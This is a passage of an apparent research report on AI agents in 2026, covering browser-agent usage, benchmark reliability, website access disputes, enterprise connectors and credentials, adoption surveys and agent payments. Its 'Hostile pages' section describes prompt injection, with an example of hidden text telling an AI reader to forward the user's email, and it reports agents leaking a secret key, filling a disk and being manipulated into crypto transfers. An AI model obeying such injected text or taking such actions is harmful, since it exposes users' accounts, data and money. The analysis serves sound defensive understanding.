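Richer countries tended to have more agent users per million people. The correlation between that figure and income per person, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.85. People in digital technology were the largest group, with 28% of agent users, followed by students with 12% and financial workers with 10%. Workers in marketing and management made the most agentic queries relative to their numbers, while those in manufacturing and public service made the fewest.

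Personal matters accounted for 55% of the queries, professional work for 30% and education for 16%. Help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9.4%. The educational share may be higher than usual because Comet opened to students worldwide in September, at the start of the academic year, and Perplexity was promoting it on campuses.

The ten most common tasks made up 55% of all queries. Seven of them involved little more than reading (searching, summarising or navigating a course site) and accounted for about 35% of queries. Two others, editing documents and managing account settings, clearly changed something and accounted for about 11%. Help with exercises could belong to either group, depending on whether the agent entered the answers. These sums are rough, since one query can contain several tasks and the automatic labels matched a hand-checked set only 81% of the time at this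 level of detail.

The websites tell a different story about access.

| Site or type of site | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|
| Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms | 12.0% |
| Email services | 11.2% |
| LinkedIn | 9.4% |
| YouTube | 7.0% |
| Amazon | 3.5% |
| Instagram | 2.6% |
| Messenger services | 2.5% |

Google's document tools, email, LinkedIn and messengers together account for 35% of queries. These services are of little use without a login, so in at least a third of cases the agent was probably working inside somebody's personal account.

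Yang and colleagues warn that their users were early adopters and that their data covered a short period. The day after the data ended, Perplexity began releasing a new version of the agent that could work in several tabs. The study is good evidence of how early adopters used a browser agent in its first months, but weaker evidence of how people use such agents in 2026.

### Reliability

The agents now do well on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of a corrected version of the older OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, mostly in one program. Several developers claim scores above the human level on the corrected version, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026).

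*OSWorld 2.0*, from XLANG Lab, tests agents on longer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and use copies of email, banking, team-chat and other services. Graders check the final state of the computer against an average of 27 points per task. An agent passes a task only if it gets every point right, but it also receives partial credit for the points it gets right.

| Model, June 2026 | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Cost per attempt |
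|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

If unfinished work is worth nothing, each task that Opus 4.8 completed cost about $350, and each one that GPT-5.5 completed cost just under $200. That assumption is harsh for a report that somebody can finish by hand, but about right for a visa application with one wrong date. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded on 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models compared by task length completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

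The agents failed by dropping conditions stated at the start, missing messages that arrived midway, guessing at missing information when they could have asked the user, and submitting work without checking it. They rarely failed at clicking or typing. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort finding and fixing its own mistakes. Some runs also caused damage. One agent published a code repository with a secret key in one of its files. Another, with 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

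Newer models have come out since June and probably do better, but their scores are hard to compare. A score of 55% may include partial credit for an agent that fully completes only one task in five. The set of tasks also varies. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses a revised release from August, includes only the 82 tasks that run offline, and counts one task whose set-up failed as zero, so comparing its results with the 20.6% doesn't measure progress.

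Agents can score low on long tasks and still get a good deal of use, because most people do not ask for long tasks. Comet's users asked it to find a product or tidy a document, which is closer to the tasks in the older benchmark than to those in the new one.

### Hostile pages

An agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers, and a language model receives that text in the same stream as its user's instructions. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into a page, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a hotel review might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to open the user's mailbox and forward the latest message. A chatbot that follows this instruction only writes a strange answer, but an agent in a browser logged in to the user's email can forward the message.

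Security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet during 2025. In one kind, the agent treated text on a malicious page as a command, and in another, a specially made web address extracted data from services the user had connected. Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt-injection weaknesses in two of the five browser-based agents in the Index. They found no public record of any agent-specific safety evaluation or outside testing for Comet. They relied on public documents and did not test the products, so a vendor may have defences that it has not described. Perplexity has published research on countering prompt injection, but no results for Comet itself.

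### Sites that shut agents out

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and the file's designers had search engines in mind. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user acts like a human assistant, so the file does not apply. Many vendors of agents that act for a user also treat the file as not applying to them. The makers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, advertise that it gets past bot-detection systems.

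A site must recognise an agent before it can block it, and vendors often make this hard. Six of the 30 agents in the Index present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, while seven publish stable details that let a site identify them. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site check where they come from.

Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts through Comet, whose agent can place orders there, and of ignoring requests to stop. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* dates the lawsuit to November 2025, but Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* dates a warning letter to that month and the lawsuit to March 2026. In March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Comet's agent from Amazon while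 the case continued.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that Comet acts on Amazon only at a user's direction, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's servers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

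The decision is the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may enter websites on behalf of their users, and it favours the agents. It is narrow, because the judges decided only whether to keep a temporary ban and their reasoning concerns hacking law. The lawsuit continues in San Francisco. The decision does not require sites to let agents in, so a shop can still try to detect and block them.

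### Where these agents sit on the scale

The court's reasoning fits access level 3, because the agent acts on the site as its user. Comet is at this level, as is any agent that works through an extension in the user's everyday browser. An agent in a fresh browser with no logins is at about level 1, although it can still submit a public form, and it moves to level 3 on each site where the user logs in. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, so it would be at level 2 if the user connected no accounts and shared no important folders, but that setup is probably unusual. OpenClaw is at level 3 when it runs on a person's main computer, for the same reason that a coding agent is.

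Some of these agents come close to level 4. Comet could complete a purchase, and at the end of 2025 Staufer and colleagues found that it proceeded on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval at checkout. Few people seem to have used this ability. Much of what Comet's users asked for in 2025 needed only level 1, but the agent had level 3 access because it ran in a browser that was already logged in.

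## How many organisations run agents inside their own systems, and what can those agents reach?

A company's internal systems are harder for an agent to enter than a website where its user is already logged in. Somebody at the company normally has to connect the agent to a payroll or order system, and decide what it may do there, before it can change anything.

### How a company gives an agent access

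A connector is a program that links an agent to one business system, such as a customer database. It gives the agent a few tools, such as finding a customer or updating an address, and turns each tool call into a request to the database. An MCP server is a connector that follows the common standard. The database accepts only requests that carry a credential, which the company can supply through a service account or a delegated login.

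A service account belongs to a program. An administrator creates an account for the agent in the database, much as she would for a new employee, and stores its key where the harness can use it. The agent has the same access no matter who is talking to it. If the account can open every customer's file, a junior employee can ask the agent about a file that he could not open himself. He may get an answer, depending on what checks the developers have added.

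A delegated login gives the agent the same access as the person using it. The employee signs in to the database once and agrees to a list of permissions, and the database issues a token that the harness sends with each request. The junior employee's agent can now open only the files he can. But a finance director's agent gets the director's access, and the database may record the agent's changes under the director's name.

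A read permission lets the holder of a credential look at records, and a write permission lets it create, change or delete them. An agent with only read permissions is at access level 1, and one with write permission on a live system is at level 3. Reading is riskier if the agent also has a tool that sends messages, because it can then pass on what it has read. Systems also differ in how finely they divide permissions. One may let an administrator grant the right to edit only phone numbers, while another has a single permission for changing anything in a customer's record.

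### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop puts an agent on its help page, with tools to look up orders, search the returns policy and issue refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and gives the order number. The model calls the look-up tool, and the connector fetches the order with a service account's key, since customers have no login to the order system. The order shows a $40 kettle that arrived nine days ago. The model then searches the policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days, calls the refund tool and tells the customer that her money is on its way.

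The customer could have typed someone else's order number, or claimed that a manager had already promised her $400. The shop can put rules against this in the agent's instructions, and the model will usually follow them, but a persistent customer may find wording that gets the model to ignore them. It is safer to put the rules in the connector, because nothing the model writes can change them there. The connector can check that the order belongs to an email address the customer has confirmed, refuse any refund above the price paid, and send anything over $100 to an employee.

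The key may also allow more than the agent needs. If the order system has one write permission covering refunds, cancellations and changes of delivery address, the shop has to grant all three to let the agent issue refunds. If the connector has no tool for cancelling orders, the agent cannot cancel one, but a thief who copies the key can. The agent can too if a developer later gives it a shell on the machine where the shop keeps the key.

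This agent is at level 4 because it issues small refunds without review. It would be at level 3 if the refund tool only queued requests for an employee to approve, and at level 1 if it had only the look-up and policy tools. The $100 limit caps the cost of one mistake, but if the model misreads the policy, it could repeat the mistake with every customer who has the same complaint.

### Counting the companies

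The most widely quoted figure on company agents comes from *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). In it, 40% of respondents from organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%.

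IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. Respondents reported how far their organisation was using agents in each function, from no use, through experimenting and piloting, to scaling. The survey defined an agent as any system built on a large general-purpose model that can plan a job of several steps and carry it out by itself. The definition doesn't specify which systems the agent can enter or with whose permission. The percentages count people, so two managers at the same bank count twice, and each may know little about agents in the other's department.

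The rise among large organisations came mostly from those already trying agents. The share experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. Use was narrow within each organisation. Across organisations of all sizes, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, and no function exceeded 12%. An organisation counts towards the 40% if it is scaling agents in any one of eleven functions.

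Companies that sell agents report higher figures. A survey by CrewAI, which makes software for building agents, found that 65% of 500 senior executives at large companies said their organisations already used them, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). It also found that 81% described adoption as fully scaled or expanding, though this presumably counts only those already using agents, since it exceeds 65%. *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution*, based on a survey of chief product officers by the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that the share of service companies piloting or using agents rose from 4.3% in August 2025 to 25% in November. A small sample, or a change in what executives call an agent, may explain as much of that rise as new deployments do.

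Official surveys have much larger samples, but few of them ask about agents. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from about 117,000 businesses. Only about 10% of those surveyed responded, so the estimates could be off if AI users were more or less willing to reply. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was just over 21% for the second quarter, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper based on the same survey and reported by the trade site TechInformed. These figures include businesses that run agents, but the survey's main question does not distinguish agents from chatbots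 that draft emails.

The clearest official figure on agents comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but it is already old. The study surveyed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those, or about 1% of all businesses, used agentic AI. The 7% probably represents fewer than 50 of the firms surveyed. The main coding products were only just becoming agents at the time, so the share is almost certainly higher now.

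More recent official surveys don't count agents separately. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has a category for "virtual agents or chat bots", which would include both an agent that issues refunds and a chatbot that only gives opening hours. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, listed large language models, image generation and robotics among its types of AI in June 2026, but had no category for agents.

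| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, May–June 2026 | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organisations of all sizes, May–June 2026 | Scaling agents in IT | 12% |
| CrewAI, a vendor, in Digital Commerce 360 | 500 senior executives, published February 2026 | Already using agents | 65% |
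| PYMNTS | Chief product officers at technology companies, November 2025 | Piloting or using agents | 31% |
| DSIT | UK businesses with 5 or more staff, February–May 2025 | Using agentic AI | about 1% |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian businesses, April–May 2026 | Using virtual agents or chatbots | about 5% |
| Bonney and colleagues | US businesses, November 2025–January 2026 | Using any AI in a business function | 18% |
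| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more staff, June 2026 | Using any AI | 35% |

### Why the figures differ

The figures vary partly because they depend on the verb used. Among the large organisations McKinsey surveyed, 40% were scaling agents, but 73% were at least experimenting with them. "Using" can include light use. According to Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026), a European Central Bank study found that around 70% of some 6,000 euro area firms used AI to some extent in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant.

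How much AI use a survey finds also depends on the size of the companies it covers, because small firms use less AI and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 18% of US firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share is between 50% and 60%. A survey of only billion-dollar companies will therefore tend to find higher use than a survey of all firms.

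Answers also depend on who in a company is asked. TechInformed lists three American figures that the Federal Reserve compared. In late 2025 about 18% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, and about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. A survey of executives by the Atlanta Fed implied that 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted it. The Federal Reserve's explanations for the differences include the wording of the questions, how much use counts as adoption, and respondents' wish to give an impressive answer. Workers also use tools that their employer has not officially adopted, which telephone interviews with the head of technology will miss.

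The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in "any of its business functions". Some of the rise in reported AI use since 2024 therefore comes from the change in wording.

Together, the surveys suggest that by mid-2026 a large minority of the biggest companies had at least one agent in regular use, while most small businesses had none. McKinsey's sample is not random, so its 40% figure is a rough estimate of that share.

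### What the deployed agents look like

Few executives could describe how their company's agents work, so it helps to survey the people who build them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams of builders and an online survey that drew 306 valid responses. Its main findings cover only the 86 survey respondents who described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers to each is smaller still.

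The best-known result, based on 60 answers, is that 68% of deployed agents (about 41) take at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Agents working in companies mostly ran in much shorter stretches than the agents in OSWorld 2.0.

The respondents came through a conference at Berkeley, an online course, a meetup and professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, but its data are from April to November 2025, so agents may well run for longer now. There seems to be no later study of company agents with as much technical detail.

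Limiting an agent to a few steps may not limit its power much. The refund agent needs only three steps, and it can pay out money on the third. The survey asked how many steps agents take before the user intervenes, and the user of a help-page agent is the customer. The customer's next message could therefore count as human intervention even if nobody at the shop has checked what the agent did. About 40% of the deployed systems mainly served external customers, and 52% served employees.

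In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. The model has freedom within each stage but cannot choose a different goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automatic checks on the results.

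The teams also limited what the agents could change. One agent that investigates faults in live systems had read-only access and wrote bug reports for engineers. Its tools were wrappers that hid the details of the production system. Three teams gave agents write access but tested their changes in a sandbox before letting them into production. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, as a delegated login would. Agents whose changes go live after automatic checks are at level 3, even though they first draft those changes in a sandbox.

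The interviewed teams may have better safeguards than most, since they agreed to discuss them, but they said they cared more about quality and correctness than security. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance as their top concern and 3% ranked governance first. The interviewed teams relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep their agents safe. Read-only access can still do harm, since 69% of the survey's deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

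### How many employees use the connections

A company can connect an agent to its systems and find that few employees use the connection. OpenAI can measure this use directly from its customers' activity. Its plugins can combine written instructions with apps that connect to a company's data, tools and actions. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) describes an example in which a sales plugin gives the agent access to customer records and the agent drafts a reply for a salesperson to review.

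OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by the number of tokens the models produce per active user. In the top tenth, which OpenAI calls frontier firms, 21% of weekly active users use plugins, compared with 9% in firms near the middle of the ranking. Among OpenAI's own staff the share is 95%, but they build the product, so this is a poor guide to what other companies will do.

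The plugin figures do not distinguish read access from write access, and the sales plugin in the example needs only read access. They also leave out connections made without a plugin, such as through a developer's own keys on a machine where Codex runs. They cover only OpenAI's customers, so they are best for comparing firms with one another.

Among OpenAI's business customers, as among Codex users generally, use is growing fastest outside engineering. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at these companies grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering. OpenAI again gives no starting numbers. For access, the kind of work these employees do with agents may matter more than the growth. In a sample of over 10 million messages, OpenAI classified 32% of recruiters' messages to agents, and 26%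 of those from sales staff, as "system and agent operations". The label suggests that they were having agents run software as well as write documents.

Low plugin use is compatible with McKinsey's 40%, because a bank with 50,000 employees can be scaling agents in its IT department while almost none of its other employees have ever used one.

### Weak returns

Tinkoff and colleagues found that many more large organisations were scaling agents than a year earlier, but the share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI was about the same, at 37%. About one in five said that running costs had led their organisation to limit its use of AI. DSIT found that 77% of British businesses using AI had seen no change in revenue. These findings may suggest that agents do not pay for themselves quickly, but they cover AI in general, so they may understate or overstate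 what agents achieve.

Some evidence points in the other direction. The 6% of McKinsey's respondents who reported the largest gains from AI were 2.7 times as likely as the others to be scaling agents other than coding agents. Agents may have raised their profits, but well-run companies may also be better at both making profits and scaling agents.

Pan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which agents failed or fell short of expectations. In five of their own 20 cases, fitting the agent into older systems with existing security rules had limited what it could do or where the company could use it. The difficulty of granting access slows level 3 deployments.

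Forecasts by enthusiastic managers are also likely to be too high. All 500 executives in CrewAI's survey planned to expand their use of agents. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau have recently forecast more accurately. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, close to the share that were using it six months later.

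Poor returns make it less likely that agents will spread quickly, but they did not stop the rise from 27% to 40%. They also don't show what existing agents can reach, since a refund agent that adds nothing to a shop's profits still has access to its order system.

### Credentials

Measuring how exposed companies are would mean counting the accounts and keys their agents hold, and comparing the permissions on each with those the agent uses. None of the figures above measures this. Companies would also struggle to make the count once the agents are connected, because an agent's service account looks much like any other program's, and a delegated login can make the agent's actions look like the employee's. An inventory is practical only if somebody registers each agent when connecting it.

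The available evidence on excess permissions is indirect. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the companies gaining most from AI were much more likely than others to be working to prevent it from taking unauthorised or unintended actions. OpenAI writes that frontier firms set clear rules on what agents can access and when they can act, but gives no figures. Some agents have too little access for the job, as in the Claude Code sessions that stopped because a credential was missing. Each stop gives the user a reason to grant broader access.

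An agent's permissions can also outlast the project that needed them. When a company cancels a pilot, its developers may switch off the agent but forget its service account, and the account's key keeps working until somebody revokes it. Cancelling projects therefore does not necessarily reduce the number of live credentials.

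## How many agents can spend money?

Some credentials, such as the refund agent's key or a developer's cloud token, let their holder commit money as well as change records. Payment companies mostly count only agents that buy things for a person or a firm. By late 2026 several companies had launched ways for agents to pay, but most businesses that reported on agents' purchases had seen very few.

### Four forms of spending authority

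| Form | Who authorises a payment | What limits it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a purchase | The user, every time | The user's review | The user or the shop, under ordinary card and return rules |
| Buying within a mandate | The user, once, in advance | A preset amount, category or period | Unsettled |
| Holding a wallet or trading account | The agent, by signing | The balance | Usually the owner of the wallet or account |
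| Running up bills | The account's owner, when handing over the key | Any cap on the account | The account's owner |

An agent that only prepares purchases is at access level 3, and a mandate moves it to level 4. Walmart announced one version of such a mandate on 21 October 2026, according to the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Each agent gets its own profile inside the customer's account, so its purchases show up separately. By default the customer approves every purchase, but they can let the agent spend up to a limit (Walmart's examples were $50, $100 and $200). Walmart may still ask for approval below the limit, and it does not let agents see card details or change the payment method.

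A user who gives an agent a mandate agrees to a sum, not to any particular item. If an agent with a $100 limit spends $90 on the wrong printer cartridges, it has stayed within its authority. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists four parties that might be responsible for such a mistake: the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model and the merchant. It concludes that existing law does not make clear which of them is responsible.

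A digital currency wallet gives an agent more freedom because the agent holds the key and signs payments itself, with no bank to refuse a suspicious payment or reverse it later. The balance is the spending limit, so an owner who puts in $20 can lose at most $20. According to Stein, criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

An agent can run up bills for computing and paid services without a payment scheme. The owner opens an account, adds a card and gives the agent a key, and the provider charges for whatever the agent uses. A hard cap on the account stops the spending, but a budget alert only emails the owner, who may not read it until the next morning.

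Firecrawl, which copies web pages for other software, charges one cent per query. A customer can open an account with a card, or an agent with a wallet can pay for a single query without an account. ibw.se.ro's *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* describes a similar service for sales teams, whose agents look up business contacts for pennies a request and pay automatically.

### One purchase, step by step

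OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for its agents, on 13 November 2026. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), so the agent only prepares purchases. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes the process.

Suppose a woman who has already added a card to the wallet asks her agent for a pair of walking boots. The agent compares shops, puts a pair in the basket and gives the shop her delivery address. Her phone shows her the item, the total and the card, and she approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint. This creates a record of what she authorised. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The shop charges this token through its normal checkout, and neither the shop nor the agent gets her real card number. Her bank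 and the network still check the payment for fraud.

If the boots fall apart, she can dispute the charge as with any other card payment. If the agent chose the wrong size and she did not notice, she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy, because there is a record that she approved that pair. The review also offers some protection against prompt injection. A malicious page might cause the agent to add a $150 gift card to the basket, but she would see it on her screen before she paid, whereas under a $200 mandate the purchase might go through.

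Some shops' systems will also decline legitimate purchases by agents, because shops have spent years building them to reject automated buyers. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention companies to reduce these refusals. For now, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use the wallet. OpenAI expects to later let users set spending limits, product categories or time periods, which would turn the wallet into a mandate.

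### Which schemes are live

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracking company TRM Labs, describes four of the new standards. The card networks also run their own programmes.

| Scheme | What it does | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Connects AI assistants to shops | Live, but OpenAI has withdrawn its main use, Instant Checkout |
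| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | Verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase | Published, with no transaction count that seems to be public |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (Google) | Gives agents, shops and payment companies one common interface | Checkout in Google's AI search and Gemini, rolling out in Canada since 4 November |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Adapts card payments to purchases that agents start | Live with nearly 50 AI partners |
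| Mastercard Agent Pay | Replaces card details with tokens and checks that the buyer authorised the agent | Live in Shopify's Shop Pay |
| x402 (Coinbase and Cloudflare) | Lets software pay for a web request in digital currency | Live since May 2025 |
| Machine Payments Protocol (Stripe and Tempo) | Handles payments between programs | Live since March 2026 |

Instant Checkout is the clearest case of a feature that launched but saw little use. Stripe and OpenAI introduced it in September 2025 to let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and promised to add over a million Shopify merchants soon. OpenAI removed it on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. TechRound reported that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not complete purchases there, and Shopify's president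 said that only about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools.

Buyers now pay in the shop's own app inside ChatGPT or on the shop's website, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. When they pay on the website, ChatGPT only refers the customer, much as a search engine does. The protocol has continued without the feature. *OpenAI’s agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026), published by the payment company Checkout.com, reports that OpenAI is expanding the protocol while leaving merchants in control of checkout.

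Many of the partners that companies announce are still running tests. Visa opened a programme for shops and payment processors on 18 November 2026 with more than 140 participants, who are testing whether existing systems recognise agent transactions. The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to how many purchases agents make.

### Purchases that agents complete

The best counts come from companies that receive the orders. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports such counts from earnings calls in autumn 2026. During the week of Halloween, outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two in a million. DoorDash, another delivery company, had received perhaps several hundred orders from agents since the agents began operating. Airbnb takes nearly half a million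 bookings a day, and its chief executive described the number from agents as "very non-material".

These counts may be too low, because a company can count only the agents it recognises. But agents would make up as much as 1% of Uber's business only if Uber missed thousands of their orders for each one it recognised.

Uber says this is because an agent saves customers almost no time, since they take a median of 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order a meal. Airbnb argues that travellers enjoy choosing where to stay. Both companies are developing their own AI tools and prefer customers to come to them directly, so they have some reason to play down outside agents.

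Meta reports much more shopping. Its personal agent, Muse, launched in September. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up within a month and a half. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits.

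Those figures don't show how many purchases Muse completed. "Shopping" could include people who compared prices and then bought elsewhere. If a quarter of 10 million people shopped and one in ten of those bought something once, Muse would have made 250,000 purchases worth about $50 million. The true figures could easily be several times higher or lower. Meta also has an interest in a high number, since it plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Even so, the Stripe detail suggests real spending. Uber's four rides are compatible with Meta's millions of shoppers if people use agents for a $200 purchase that takes an evening of comparison, but not to book a taxi.

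The card networks process purchases at every kind of shop, and they report few by agents, even though they sell services to agents and would gain from claiming more. Visa's chief executive expects agents' purchases to remain a very small part of its business through 2027, according to Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Mastercard's chief executive said the numbers were not yet significant but were rising every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

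In July Mastercard cited research that attributed 0.4% of the world's online purchases, and 0.2% of their value, to agents. The average purchase through an agent would then be worth half as much as the average online purchase, which is hard to reconcile with Muse's $200. The share is also about 2,500 times the share at Uber. The researchers may have counted as "agent-mediated" any sale in which an AI assistant referred the shopper to the seller, and in most of those sales a person would have paid in the usual way.

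### Willingness to delegate

In Visa's survey of American consumers, published in September 2026, 72% had used an AI assistant but only 23% trusted AI to handle their payments. Okta, which sells login software, found that 31% would let an agent complete a purchase without checking it first, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. These shares are far higher than any measured share of purchases made by agents, as one would expect from surveys about something few people have tried. The same article reports that the consulting firm Bain found 24% of American online shoppers planned to start their holiday shopping on an AI platform. That figure covers product research, not purchases delegated to an agent.

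Merchants are cautious too. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Expands Agentic Suite to Help Merchants Scale AI Shopping* (2026), 26% of merchants planned to invest within a year in letting agents complete a customer's checkout. Nearly half classed functions such as autonomous checkout as "later or never".

### Payments between programs

It is impractical for a person to approve a one-cent payment, and a fixed card fee would be more than the purchase price. The x402 payment protocol addresses both problems. An agent requests data from a server, and the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A third party, called the facilitator, checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The server then sends the data, without anyone having reviewed the payment. Nearly all the money moves in USDC,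 a digital currency pegged to the US dollar.

The ledger is public, so anyone can count the payments, but much of the traffic is artificial. Traders sometimes pay themselves to make a service look busy. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the analytics firm Artemis classified an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?* reports that the share had fallen to between 20% and 30% about 250 days after the launch, and that total transactions had also fallen. Estimates of volume vary widely with the filter used. For one 30-day period, x402's own website showed $24 million, the data company Allium about $3 million and Artemis less than $2 million, according to CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*.

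Hodge went further and asked how many of the real payments came from agents. He started with all $52.7 million that known facilitators had settled since May 2025, in 198.9 million transactions. He removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests:

- The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size.
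- The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to have registered publicly as an agent or to have bought from more than one seller.

Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money passed Hodge's tests for agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over roughly sixteen months. He puts recent agent spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His tests treat an agent that repeatedly buys one thing at one price as an ordinary script, so they may miss many agents. They may also count as agents some scripts that pay varying prices. Even if he missed nine out of ten agents, the total would still be tiny compared with the revenue of a single large supermarket.

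Visa and Artemis separately estimated $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions by April 2026, excluding artificial trades but without trying to identify which transactions agents made. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 14 cents. A later version of the analysis put the volume at $19 million and found that about 4,000 wallets did roughly 90% of the spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. The newer Machine Payments Protocol settled about $25,000 in its first weeks.

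No reliable count of agents that trade cryptocurrency seems to exist. Ordinary trading programs are much older than language models, and a script's payment looks the same on the ledger as an agent's. Much of x402's volume in late 2025 was speculation, apparently by people creating novelty coins, and Hodge could not tell from the ledger who or what had started the payments. Stein found that the number of published tools for financial transactions was growing fast, but a published tool may have no users.

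### An agent with a shop

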